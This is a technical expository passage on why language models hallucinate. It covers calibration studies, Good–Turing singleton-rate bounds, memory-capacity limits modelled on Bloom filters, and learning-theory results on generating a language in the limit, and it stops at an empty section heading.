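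Measurements on real models mostly agree with the prediction that pretraining produces well-calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports tests of whether models' confidence in the meaning of an answer matched how often the answer was right, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. Nearly all the base models, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. They became underconfident when they reasoned step by step before answering, and post-training could also break calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that instruction tuning and reinforcement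 learning from human feedback harm calibration even when they improve accuracy.

None of these studies measured δ itself. Measuring it would require comparing how often training texts and the model's own texts pass the threshold 1/|E|, and nobody knows |E| for open-ended writing.

### Good–Turing estimation

Getting an error rate from the theorem requires knowing how badly the model does at Is-It-Valid. For arbitrary facts, its performance depends on how many facts the training data omit. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate that number from the data alone, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

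Suppose we draw N items at random from some distribution. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw will be an item we haven't seen, and we estimate it as the number of items that appear exactly once, divided by N. This works because the order of the draws doesn't matter. Each draw has the same chance of being a singleton as the last draw, which is a singleton if it differs from the N − 1 before it. The expected singleton rate is therefore exactly the chance that a draw is new after N − 1 others. One more draw lowers that chance by at most 1/N, so the estimate's expected value is within 1/N of the expected missing mass after N draws.

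The estimate works for any distribution. After a million draws, it is within about 0.006 of the true missing mass with 99% probability, according to the bound in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues.

### The Arbitrary Facts theorem

Kalai and colleagues apply this to a world of questions and answers. Each prompt c, such as a request for one person's birthday, has a set of possible answers. Chance picks the correct one, with all answers equally likely and no connection between prompts. Training text gives either the correct answer or an abstention, at a rate that may differ from prompt to prompt. Both count as valid, and E_c is the set of wrong answers to c. The singleton rate sr is the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number of training examples N. With probability at least 99%, any learning algorithm produces a model with

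err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The main step of the proof concerns prompts whose answers never appear in the training data. The learner has no information about these answers, so they can be treated as if they were chosen at random after training, when the classifier has already fixed which answers it will accept. Is-It-Valid gives the correct answer to a prompt the same weight as all its wrong answers together, so the classifier's expected error rate on these prompts is one half, whichever answers it accepts. Doubling this error gives the missing mass, counted over answered questions only, which the singleton rate estimates. The term 2/min|E_c| comes from the general theorem, since each prompt has two valid responses, the answer and the abstention. The term with √N accounts for random variation in the training sample.

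Each birthday prompt has 364 wrong dates, so 2/min|E_c| is about 0.0055. Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20. The table shows how the bound depends on N, which here counts training examples about birthdays, not all pages in a web corpus.

| N | Allowance for bad luck | Lower bound on err | Upper bound for the best-case learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.903 | −0.71 − δ | 0.33 |
| 10⁶ | 0.118 | 0.08 − δ | 0.21 |
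| 10⁸ | 0.015 | 0.18 − δ | 0.20 |

With ten thousand examples, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is negative, so the theorem is vacuous. Even if δ is zero, the bound becomes positive only at about 330,000 examples.

The last column comes from the other half of the theorem. Kalai and colleagues describe a learner with δ = 0 whose error rate, with probability at least 99%, satisfies

err ≤ sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N.

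This learner memorises every answer in its data. If a prompt's answer is not in the data, it abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Since a calibrated model can achieve this error rate, nobody can prove a substantially higher minimum for all calibrated models. The upper bound does not guarantee the error rate of a real network, which may lose or distort answers that this learner memorises.

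Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Both percentages depend on how often each person comes up, so neither is a share of people. If a million training examples contain 200,000 people who appear once each and 1,000 celebrities who appear 800 times each, the singleton rate is 20%, because its denominator is the number of examples, although more than 99% of the people appear only once. The error rate is likewise the share of questions the model answers wrongly when popular people are asked about more often.

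The theorem also does not imply that the model errs about people it has read about once, since the best-case learner gets all 201,000 of them right. That learner errs about people who are absent from the data, and the number of singletons only indicates how often those absent people will come up.

Adding abstentions to the training text also has limited benefit, because a calibrated model abstains about as often as its training text does, and people who write about someone's birthday usually know it. Kalai and Vempala observe that writers who begin a sentence by naming a fact seldom end it by saying they don't know.

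### Three models that never err

Some language models make no errors, so the general theorem's lower bound on their errors must be zero or less. The part of the inequality that brings the bound this low, or the reason it does so, differs from case to case.

If a model answers "I don't know" to everything and abstentions make up 1% of the training distribution, the classifier accepts only the abstention and rejects all other valid texts, so 2 × err_iiv is 0.99. But the model gives the abstention probability 1, while the training distribution gives it 0.01, so δ is also 0.99 and cancels the misclassification term. For the same reason, the bound does not force the database program with its calculator to make errors.

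Another example is a model that picks a random training document and repeats it. If the data omit 20% of the distribution, the classifier rejects that 20%, and 2 × err_iiv is 0.20. The model gives the documents it has seen a total probability of 1, while p gives them 0.80, so δ is 0.20 and again cancels the misclassification term. Horokh and Rizzo describe a similar model with δ = 0, but theirs draws from the whole valid set V, which is the same as repeating the training data only if those data omit nothing. The repeating model also does badly on the pretraining objective, because it gives probability zero to every text it hasn't seen, which makes its loss on the full distribution infinite.

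The last model equals the true distribution, p̂ = p, so δ is zero. The classifier still rejects valid texts whose probability under p is at most 1/|E|. There are at most |V| of these, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|, a term already included in the bound. This model is calibrated and makes no errors, but when facts are arbitrary, a learner could match p only by having seen every answer or by guessing the missing ones correctly.

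The theorem therefore shows that a model cannot be well calibrated and make few errors if it cannot tell valid texts from invalid ones. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, and in a 2025 preprint Kalai and colleagues write that it is inevitable only for base models.

### Experiments on singleton facts and miscalibration

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first used bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts were film records from IMDb, each with an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. Each model learned from 10,000 records and then generated 10,000 of its own. Miao and Kearns counted any generated record that wasn't in the full set of true ones as a hallucination.

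As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the slope the bound would give if miscalibration were ignored, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so they used the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effects and didn't try to fit its coefficients.

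They then made the models miscalibrated on purpose. Counting 312 training records (about 6% of the data in that run) twice halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every record twice had no such effect, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The reduction likely occurs because extra weight on some known facts draws probability away from unseen combinations. At the extreme, the model only repeats its training data.

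The second set of experiments fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies with seven attributes, such as birth date, college and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. For T5-small, at a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but hallucination remained high.

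The paper's abstract reports that 40% figure, but the result didn't hold for the design that most chatbots use. T5 has separate parts for reading and writing, while GPT-2, like most current chatbots, has a single network that continues a text. In the two GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased hallucination, while repetition early in training reduced it by 8–10%. So miscalibration can accompany either more errors or fewer. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies that a model that falls below the singleton rate must be miscalibrated, but not that every miscalibrated model falls below that rate.

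The experiments in *Innovation* are weaker evidence about falsehood because they tested whether generated texts were well formed, and a well-formed review can still be untrue. *Innovation* trained models on 2,350 short customer reviews to predict each word from up to six preceding words, then asked a human judge and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged not to be reviews closely followed the share of texts that were new.

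### New statements that are true

If nearly every unseen statement is false, then a model that makes more new statements gains only more errors. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this assumption also makes scientific discovery almost impossible. They replace it with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible without settling. Each of these is true with a probability between α and β. (This α has nothing to do with the rescaling factor above.)

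If a model spreads its probability over frontier statements that each have an even chance of being true, it will produce on average one discovery per falsehood. If that chance instead lies between α and β, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods on the frontier lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). The lower and upper bounds on discoveries both contain the same singleton rate, minus the calibration error in the lower bound and plus the calibration error in the upper bound.

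Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, setting the singleton rate of the training data and measuring what changed. Despite the paper's title, the study doesn't trace individual outputs back to particular documents. In the materials task, the model had to propose a chemical formula with given properties. The training formulas came from a November 2024 snapshot of a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in its September 2025 snapshot. In the genomics task, the model had to find a single edit to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types.

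The researchers used eleven singleton rates from 0% to 100%, with three training sets of 10,000 materials or 20,000 sequences at each rate. A second stage of training added 4,000 examples, with written reasoning for the materials task. Discoveries rose with the singleton rate in both tasks, for both models and after both stages. They also rose when the number of distinct chemical systems was held constant, so greater variety in the data doesn't explain the result. On held-out materials from the same snapshot as the training data, hallucinations rose with discoveries.

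Training on the same data three or five times instead of once removed the trend. Repetition left the singleton rate of the original data unchanged, but calibration error now rose with that rate, and discoveries stayed roughly flat. This fits the role of calibration in the bounds. It also matters for the earlier argument that low loss implies small δ, because that argument is weakest when a model has trained repeatedly on a limited sample.

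The experiments define a singleton differently from the theorem. In the materials task, it is a set of elements that occurs in only one training example, although one set can form several materials, as hydrogen and oxygen form both water and hydrogen peroxide. In the genomics task, it is a sequence with no close relative in the data. The experiments also count a proposal as correct only if it matches the recorded answer exactly, so a different material that meets the specification earns no credit. The results still suggest that removing singletons from the data to reduce hallucination has a drawback, since the models in these tasks then also found fewer new truths.

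### Where the singleton bound does not apply

The bound is a minimum error rate, and it is close to zero for facts that the training data repeat. Country capitals appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models seldom get them wrong. Kalai and Vempala also expect few singletons among references to books and articles, because authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and indexes copy them. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. This is consistent with the theorem, since error rates can be higher than the minimum, but something other than singletons must cause these errors, perhaps limited memory.

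It is uncertain how common singletons are in real corpora. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, the share of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows, and that unremarkable details in meeting notes may never be repeated. Developers also delete duplicate documents before training, which turns some repeated facts into singletons. But Good–Turing estimation requires a random sample from the original distribution, and a corpus with duplicates removed no longer is one, so its singleton rate may overstate how much is missing.

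The argument fails for a different reason with systematic facts, which follow from a rule. A learner that has never seen the inequality 17 < 252395 can still work out that it is true, so its classifier can do better than chance. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about such facts. The general Is-It-Valid theorem still applies, and it implies errors if the model represents the rule badly, as can happen when a chatbot counts letters. Many real facts are partly systematic. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model that learns the habit can write true sentences about days it has never read about.

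Facts supplied in the prompt are another exception. A model summarising an article can compare each sentence of its summary with the article, so its mistakes don't follow from the missing mass.

Retrieval, which lets a model consult outside documents as it answers, breaks the main step of the Arbitrary Facts proof. That step requires the model's output to be independent of any answer absent from the training data. If the model looks up a birthday in a reliable register, its output depends on the correct date, and the singleton rate of its training data no longer sets a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues state in their preprint that their analysis covers search-and-retrieval models. This is true of the general inequality, which holds for any p̂, but good retrieval can make err_iiv small. Even a database built only from the training data could correct the network's errors about facts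 in that data, though it could not supply missing facts.

Post-training, which matters most for the chatbots that people use, can teach a model to abstain about obscure people. This raises δ and lowers the minimum error rate, but δ can also rise without the model abstaining. In the example with 1,000 birthdays, suppose post-training makes the model answer "1 January" with complete confidence for each of the 200 people it knows nothing about, none of whom was born on that day. Then δ is 0.2 and the minimum error rate falls to about zero, yet the model is still wrong 20% of the time. If it said "I don't know" for those 200 people, it would never be wrong. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorem, and which one a developer gets depends partly on whether the tests used in development reward guessing.

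## Does limited memory force a model to assert false facts?

Suppose a model's training data contain no mistakes and include every fact anyone will ask about. The singleton-rate bound then gives no reason to expect errors, because it concerns facts with too little support in the data. Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that the model may still accept false claims, because its parameters can hold only limited information.

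In this setting, the model receives a claim, such as a name with a birthday, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the claim is to be true. The facts are chosen at random from a much larger set of plausible claims, and all the other claims count as false, so no pattern distinguishes facts from falsehoods. The model therefore only has to remember which claims it saw and never has to guess about unseen facts.

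### Bloom filters

Burton Bloom introduced a compact memory for this task in 1970. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program uses several hash functions to map it to seemingly random positions in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To check an item later, the program accepts it if all of its positions hold a 1. Listed items always pass, and an unlisted item passes, as a false positive, only if the listed items happen to have set all of its bits.

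A web browser could use such a filter to check addresses against a list of dangerous sites without storing the addresses. The filter would never miss a listed site but would sometimes flag a harmless one. The corresponding language model recalls every fact it has learned but also accepts some falsehoods.

### The minimum memory per fact

Suppose a filter accepts every fact on its list and a fraction ε of all other claims. Larry Carter and colleagues proved in 1978 that such a filter needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits per fact when the list is a tiny part of all possible claims. If there are u possible claims, each state of the filter's memory accepts about εu of them and works only for lists that lie entirely within that set. A random list of n facts does so with probability about εⁿ. Covering every possible list therefore takes at least (1/ε)ⁿ states, and distinguishing that many states takes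 n log₂(1/ε) bits.

A false-positive rate of 1% requires log₂ 100 (about 6.6) bits per fact. With 4 bits per fact, the rate can't fall below 2⁻⁴, or about 6%, and each additional bit halves this minimum.

These percentages are shares of all false claims, not of a model's answers. For each person, 364 possible birthdays are wrong, so a memory with 4 bits per person would accept about 22 wrong dates along with the right one.

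The formula also implies that a false-positive rate of zero requires infinite memory, but only because it lets the ratio of falsehoods to facts grow without limit. Each person has only 365 possible birthdays, so a table can store birthdays without error in log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits per person.

### Where the KL divergence comes from

Guo and Li extend this bound from yes/no answers to scores. Let P be the distribution of the model's scores on facts, and Q the distribution of its scores on false claims. When facts are numerous but rare among all claims, the memory needs at least

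KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

bits per fact. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if facts and falsehoods get the same scores and grows as the two distributions separate. The theorem takes limits on the average error for facts and for falsehoods, and finds the P and Q within those limits that have the smallest divergence. Some memory can come as close to that minimum as desired. Information theorists call this a rate-distortion theorem, because it relates the amount of storage to the amount of error.

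The formula comes from searching a long numbered list of scoring functions, each of which gives every claim an independent random score drawn from Q. The probability that a function gives the n facts scores that look like draws from P is about 2^(−n·KL), so finding one means searching about 2^(n·KL) functions. The memory only has to store that function's number, which takes n·KL bits. For a Bloom-type filter, a random function accepts all n facts with probability εⁿ, which again gives log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

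### Why the optimum is a confident error

A common training objective for such scores is log-loss, which for a score of x is −ln x if the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. Guo and Li prove that, for given average losses, exactly one pair of score distributions, one for facts and one for false claims, uses the least memory. Every fact gets the same score, x*. A fraction q of the false claims also gets x*, and the rest get 0. This takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so with 4 bits q is again about 6%.

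The model's memory lets it rule out some claims but not distinguish facts from false claims among the rest. Scoring the facts at 0.9 and the remaining false claims at a more cautious 0.5 would require telling them apart, which takes more memory. Both therefore get the same score, so no threshold can remove these errors while keeping the facts.

That score depends on how training weights facts and falsehoods. If they have equal total weight, the loss is lowest at x* = 1/(1 + q), or about 0.94 with 4 bits per fact. This score is well calibrated for a test in which half the claims are true. But if someone tries all 365 dates for each person, only about one accepted date in 23 is correct. If training had weighted every date equally, the best shared score would have been about 0.04, and the model would still confuse the same claims but with low confidence.

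### Forgetting some facts instead

Under log-loss, rejecting a fact outright by scoring it 0 incurs an infinite loss. In a system that makes yes/no decisions, rejecting a fact incurs only a finite loss, and Guo and Li derive the minimum memory for that case too. The table applies their formula to a budget of 4 bits per fact.

| False claims accepted | Facts recognised, at best |
|---|---|
| 6.25% | 100% |
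| 1% | 73% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 24% |

Limited memory therefore forces a trade-off between accepting falsehoods and failing to recognise facts, but it doesn't force a model to accept any particular share of falsehoods. If the model says "I don't know" whenever it rejects a claim, accepting fewer falsehoods means lower coverage. Only accepting no falsehoods at all requires rejecting every fact, and that result again depends on an unlimited supply of falsehoods.

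The choice of loss also matters here. Changing the weights in log-loss changes x* but not q, as long as the model stores the same amount of information. A loss with a mild penalty for forgetting and a heavy one for false acceptance would favour the lower rows of the table.

### Experiments with random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li trained small transformers, with between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, to score 15,145 random 15-letter strings (the facts) near 1 and fresh random strings near 0. Storing the facts exactly would take about 58 bits per string. Most false strings scored near 0, but a visible group scored as high as the facts. The divergence between the two score distributions was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for the losses the models reached.

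Giving facts more weight sharply increased false positives and reduced the information stored per fact, so in practice the loss also affects the memory budget. In runs where facts made up 0.3% of all strings, the theoretical minimum for the observed losses was 1.61 bits per fact with equal weights and 1.31 bits when facts had four times the weight. A model at the theoretical optimum would accept 33% of false strings in the first case and 40% in the second. The fit was worse when facts made up 30% of all strings, with the models 40–45% above the minimum.

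A second set of experiments trained Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with two billion parameters, using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones. The 10,000 facts were either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs (book identifiers). The false ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits. All twelve runs were 14–22% above the minimum, and real ISBNs gave no advantage over random numbers.

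The added parameters stored 0.17 to 0.27 bits each, compared with about 2 bits in the models trained from scratch. Guo and Li attribute this to the limited changes that LoRA can make to a model. But *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per added parameter for random sequences on a similar model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the training set-up may be a better explanation.

All of Guo and Li's models learned from labelled falsehoods, whereas a base model learns by predicting text, without such labels. The experiments show that trained networks come close to the theoretical optimum on this task, but they are weaker evidence about why chatbots hallucinate.

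### Learning rules and memorising facts

Real knowledge also includes rules, which *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds to the random-fact setting. (Gengze Xu, the lead author, did not work on the diagonal theorems.) Some facts are atomic, meaning that no rule predicts them, and further facts follow from these by rules. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, it follows by rule that Carol is Alice's grandmother.

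The paper divides the information that a model retains about its training data into three parts. One concerns the rules, another the atomic facts, and the last records which facts happened to be in the training sample. The parts add up to the total, so if the total is at most C bits, they compete for space. For a model that recognises all n₁ atomic facts, the share β of false atomic claims that it accepts satisfies

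β ≥ 2^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n₁).

The paper uses natural logarithms, but this version is in bits. C_rule is the least information needed to identify the rules with the required reliability. If there are N equally likely sets of rules and no mistakes are allowed, C_rule is log₂ N. C_gen is a lower bound on the information about the sample, and it grows with the square of the gap between the model's error on training data and its error on held-out data.

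For example, suppose a model has 5 million bits for a million atomic facts. If the rules take up a million bits and C_gen is zero, 4 bits per fact remain, so β is at least 6%. Without the rules, the minimum would be 3%.

The bound assumes that the atomic facts are chosen at random, independently of the rules, and that false atomic claims vastly outnumber true ones. It also requires perfect recall of atomic facts. It doesn't count the memory that rules save. A model that has learned the grandmother rule doesn't need to store each grandmother separately, which could leave more room for atomic facts.

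Gengze Xu and colleagues tested the competition with transformers of 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters. When they raised the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 and kept the number of training facts constant, models of a given size generally accepted more false atomic claims. Large enough models accepted none. However, the threshold for acceptance was the lowest score of any true fact, atomic or derived, so one badly learned derived fact could lower it enough for a model to accept many false atomic claims, even if its memory of the atomic facts was intact.

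### Do current models run out of room?

Estimates of capacity depend on the set-up. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter in small GPT-style models trained on random sequences. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.04 to 2.19 bits on its larger sets of random facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for random labels. Repetition also affects how much a model stores. In earlier work that Basareh and colleagues review, models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.

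At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. By the classical bound, that is enough for at most 2.4 billion random facts with a false-positive rate of 1%. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size that learned from far more text, about 7 terabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters. Basareh and colleagues point out that the experiments behind this estimate stopped training while recall was still improving, so fewer parameters might be enough.

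Guo and Li argue that the space available for rare facts is much smaller than these totals, because training favours language and other common patterns. They cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles, in which a model with about 253 million parameters reached about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times. But at 2 bits per parameter, that model had room for over 1,200 bits per profile, probably far more than a profile requires. So the model probably had space left for the rare facts that training had not stored, and more repetition might have helped as much as more parameters. If the space available for rare facts depends on training in this way, nobody can calculate it from a chatbot's size, and the theorem gives no error rate for a deployed model.

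Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and asked it to complete the statement or answer a question. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in two phrasings and in both directions (for example, where a band first played, and which band first played there). To pass, a model had to answer all four versions correctly more than half the time.

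By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered directly and 11–12% when they could reason first. Storage was a bigger problem for small models. In Gemma 3, 85% of the facts were missing from the one-billion-parameter version and 23% from the 27-billion-parameter version.

Rare facts showed the same pattern. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63% of the stored facts in the first group and 85% in the second. Most failures of the largest models in this test had a cause other than a shortage of memory. A shortage could still matter for more obscure facts, since those on Wikipedia are relatively prominent.

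Training can make a model store falsehoods, and extra capacity alone would not prevent this. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that rewarding correct final answers in reinforcement learning also makes models memorise false statements from their own reasoning. The effect was just as strong for statements the models had retracted, and it was strongest on hard questions.

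### What retrieval changes

The memory bound applies to all the information about the facts that a system can consult, and a database can add to this information using little storage. An exact list of the 15,145 strings in Guo and Li's experiment would fit in about 110 kilobytes. Guo and Li give this added information as a reason why retrieval reduces hallucination, though they did not test it. Retrieval could also help with facts that a model has stored but can't recall, since the retrieved passage states the answer. The system must still find the right passage and read it correctly, and the theorem does not limit errors in either step.

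## Can a learner produce only valid text and still cover the whole language?

The memory bound and the singleton-rate bound would eventually stop applying to a learner with unlimited memory and an endless supply of true examples. The learner could still produce falsehoods, because true examples don't show what lies outside the language. Learning theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s.

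In this theory, a language is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English, the programs that compile, or the true statements about some subject. The learner has a list of candidate languages and can check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. One candidate is the target language, but the learner doesn't know which. A string is valid if it belongs to the target, and any output outside the target is a hallucination.

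In a simple example, natural numbers stand in for strings. The collection contains N, the set of all natural numbers, and, for each number i, the set N∖{i}, which has every number except i. So at most one number is invalid, and the learner has to work out which one, if any.

### Identifying a language from examples

In 1967 Mark Gold described language learning as a game against an adversary, an imaginary opponent who makes the task as hard as the rules allow. The adversary picks a target language and shows the learner its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed. Every valid string must eventually appear, and no invalid string may appear. After each string, the learner guesses the language but isn't told whether the guess is right. The learner identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

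No learner can do this for the example collection. The adversary shows 2, 3, 4 and so on, holding back 1, until the learner guesses N∖{1}, which it must eventually do because that may be the target. The adversary then shows 1, holds back the smallest number that hasn't appeared yet, and continues with larger ones until the learner guesses that the held-back number is missing. Then the adversary shows that number too and holds back another. If this goes on forever, every number appears, so the target is N, but the learner has named a wrong language infinitely often.

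Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly which collections a learner can identify. Every language in the collection must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings that isn't contained in any smaller language from the collection that lies inside it. N∖{5} has one because no other language in the collection lies inside it, but N has none, since any finite set of numbers leaves out some i and is therefore contained in N∖{i}. If N were removed, the learner could identify the remaining languages by always guessing that the missing number is the smallest one it hasn't seen. Every finite collection meets Angluin's condition, but Gold had already shown that some very simple infinite ones can't be identified, including the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

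### Generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, keep the game but change the learner's task. Instead of naming the language, the learner outputs one string at each step. It succeeds if, from some point on, every output is valid and new, meaning that it isn't among the examples so far. One algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages. (A collection is countable if its members fit in a list with a first, a second and so on. The languages must be infinite because a finite one would run out of new strings.)

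In the example, the learner can output a number larger than any it has seen or already output. Its outputs always increase, so it can output the missing number at most once, and it makes no errors after that, despite never identifying the language it is generating from.

The general algorithm works by using the order of the list. A candidate is consistent if it contains all the examples so far, and critical if it is also contained in every consistent candidate before it. At step t, the algorithm looks at the first t candidates and outputs an unseen string from the last critical one.

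1. Some candidates listed before the target lack one of its strings. Each of them stops being consistent when that string appears. There are finitely many, so at some point they have all dropped out.
2. From then on, every consistent candidate listed before the target contains the whole target. The target is therefore critical.
3. Any critical candidate listed after the target lies inside it. So the last critical candidate contains only valid strings.

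Suppose the list runs N, N∖{1}, N∖{2} and so on, and the target is N∖{5}. Once 1 to 4 have appeared and the algorithm has reached N∖{5}, the only critical candidates are N and N∖{5}, and it generates from N∖{5}. It does the same if the target is N and the adversary has not yet shown 5. It then avoids 5 until 5 appears, after which it may start avoiding another number. With other collections, the set it draws from can keep shrinking to a smaller and smaller share of the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether every algorithm that achieves validity must give up breadth in this way.

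### The trade-off between hallucination and breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered yes for a large class of learners. In their main setting, the examples are random draws from a distribution that gives every valid string a positive probability. The learner outputs a generator, which is also a probability distribution over strings. The generator's support is the set of strings to which it gives positive probability, and there are two requirements:

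- Consistency: as the number of examples grows, the probability that the support contains only valid, unseen strings tends to 1.
- Breadth: as the number of examples grows, the probability that the support contains every valid, unseen string tends to 1.

If a collection of languages is not identifiable in the limit, no learner can produce only valid text and still cover the whole target language, provided that a program can decide whether its generator can output any given string. Any system that writes one token at a time meets this condition, even if it calls other programs along the way. The proof uses the generator to build an identifier. Suppose the generator's possible outputs and the examples together made up exactly the target. A program could then compare this combined set with each candidate language on the first n strings and name the first candidate that matched. As n grew, its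 guesses would settle on the target, which is impossible if the collection is not identifiable.

In the example, suppose that every number up to 100 except 57 has appeared. If the target is N, a generator that leaves out 57 sacrifices breadth, and if the target is N∖{57}, a generator that includes it hallucinates. Unless 57 appears, the generator can never tell which of these is the target. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) proves that no generator of any kind meets both requirements for the integer version of this collection. The proof uses an adversary that holds numbers back, much as in the identification proof. *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, a second paper by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), drops the condition about the support and shows that a countable collection allows exact breadth without hallucination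 if and only if it passes Angluin's test.

As in the Kalai–Vempala framework, a model hallucinates here if it gives any invalid string a positive probability. A standard language model gives every possible next token some positive probability, so by definition it has full breadth and hallucinates. We therefore can't infer from the trade-off how often a model errs.

### Weaker forms of breadth

The trade-off is less severe if the generator may omit a finite number of valid strings, which Kalavasis and colleagues call approximate breadth. This is possible for the example collection, because a generator can output every number above the largest example so far. Once an example larger than i has appeared, all the generator's outputs are valid, and it omits only finitely many numbers.

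However, this generator never stops changing, while real training eventually ends. If the generator has to settle on a final set of strings, approximate breadth again requires that the collection of languages pass Angluin's test. In the example, the adversary can withhold a number that the generator includes. The generator must eventually drop that number, because it may be invalid. The adversary then shows it and withholds another, which forces the generator to change infinitely often.

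For some collections, no generator can achieve approximate breadth. Charikar and Pabbaraju consider the set of all integers together with, for each i, the set of integers from −i upwards. A generator that covers all the integers must include infinitely many negative ones, but if the target starts at −i, all but finitely many of these are wrong. The adversary starts with 0, 1, 2 and so on. It waits until the generator includes only finitely many negative numbers, then reveals −1 and continues in the same way. No generator can meet even a more lenient standard for this collection, which allows finitely many errors and counts the generator's earlier outputs toward coverage.

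Another approach is to measure what share of the target the learner eventually produces. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei proved that for every countable collection, a learner can produce at least half of the target, measured along a fixed ordering of the strings, while making only finitely many errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) explain in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that no learner can guarantee more than half because it gets no credit for strings that the adversary shows first. So a learner can avoid hallucination in the limit without limiting itself to a tiny part of the language, although it can't guarantee covering all of it.

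### Hallucination at a limited rate

Panigrahi and colleagues also study learners that keep making errors forever but at a limited rate. The error rate is the long-run share of steps on which the output is invalid or has already been shown. For countable collections, a learner can succeed with only finitely many errors, so the new theorems concern uncountable collections, which are too large to fit in any list.

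One of these collections uses an infinite tree in which every node has two children. A node at depth d holds d strings, and each language consists of all the strings along one infinite path from the root. When the adversary shows a string from some node, the learner can safely output another string from that node. It has no safe output only when the adversary shows the node's last string, because the path could continue to either child. The adversary can force errors this way infinitely often, but deeper nodes take longer to exhaust. In the first million steps it can exhaust at most 1,413 nodes, so the learner errs in at most 0.14% of those steps, and the error rate tends to zero. No learner can make only finitely many errors on this collection. For each error rate above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues build a collection that a learner can generate at that rate but not at any lower one.

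In the extreme case, the collection contains every infinite set of natural numbers, and no learner can achieve an error rate below 1. After each output, the adversary chooses as its next example a number larger than everything that either side has produced. The target is the set of all numbers the adversary shows. Each of the learner's outputs is therefore either an old example or a number the adversary has permanently skipped, so the learner never produces a new member of the target. As in the diagonal impossibility theorems, the adversary builds the target to contradict the learner. The earlier guarantees depend heavily on a limited list of candidates, because when every infinite set is a candidate, the examples place no restriction on which numbers come next.

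Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth. For one collection, a learner can limit itself to finitely many errors, but no learner can produce more than a vanishing share of the target, whatever its error rate. *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation* (2025) describes two uncountable collections that a learner can generate separately but not when they are merged.

### What truthful training data cannot settle

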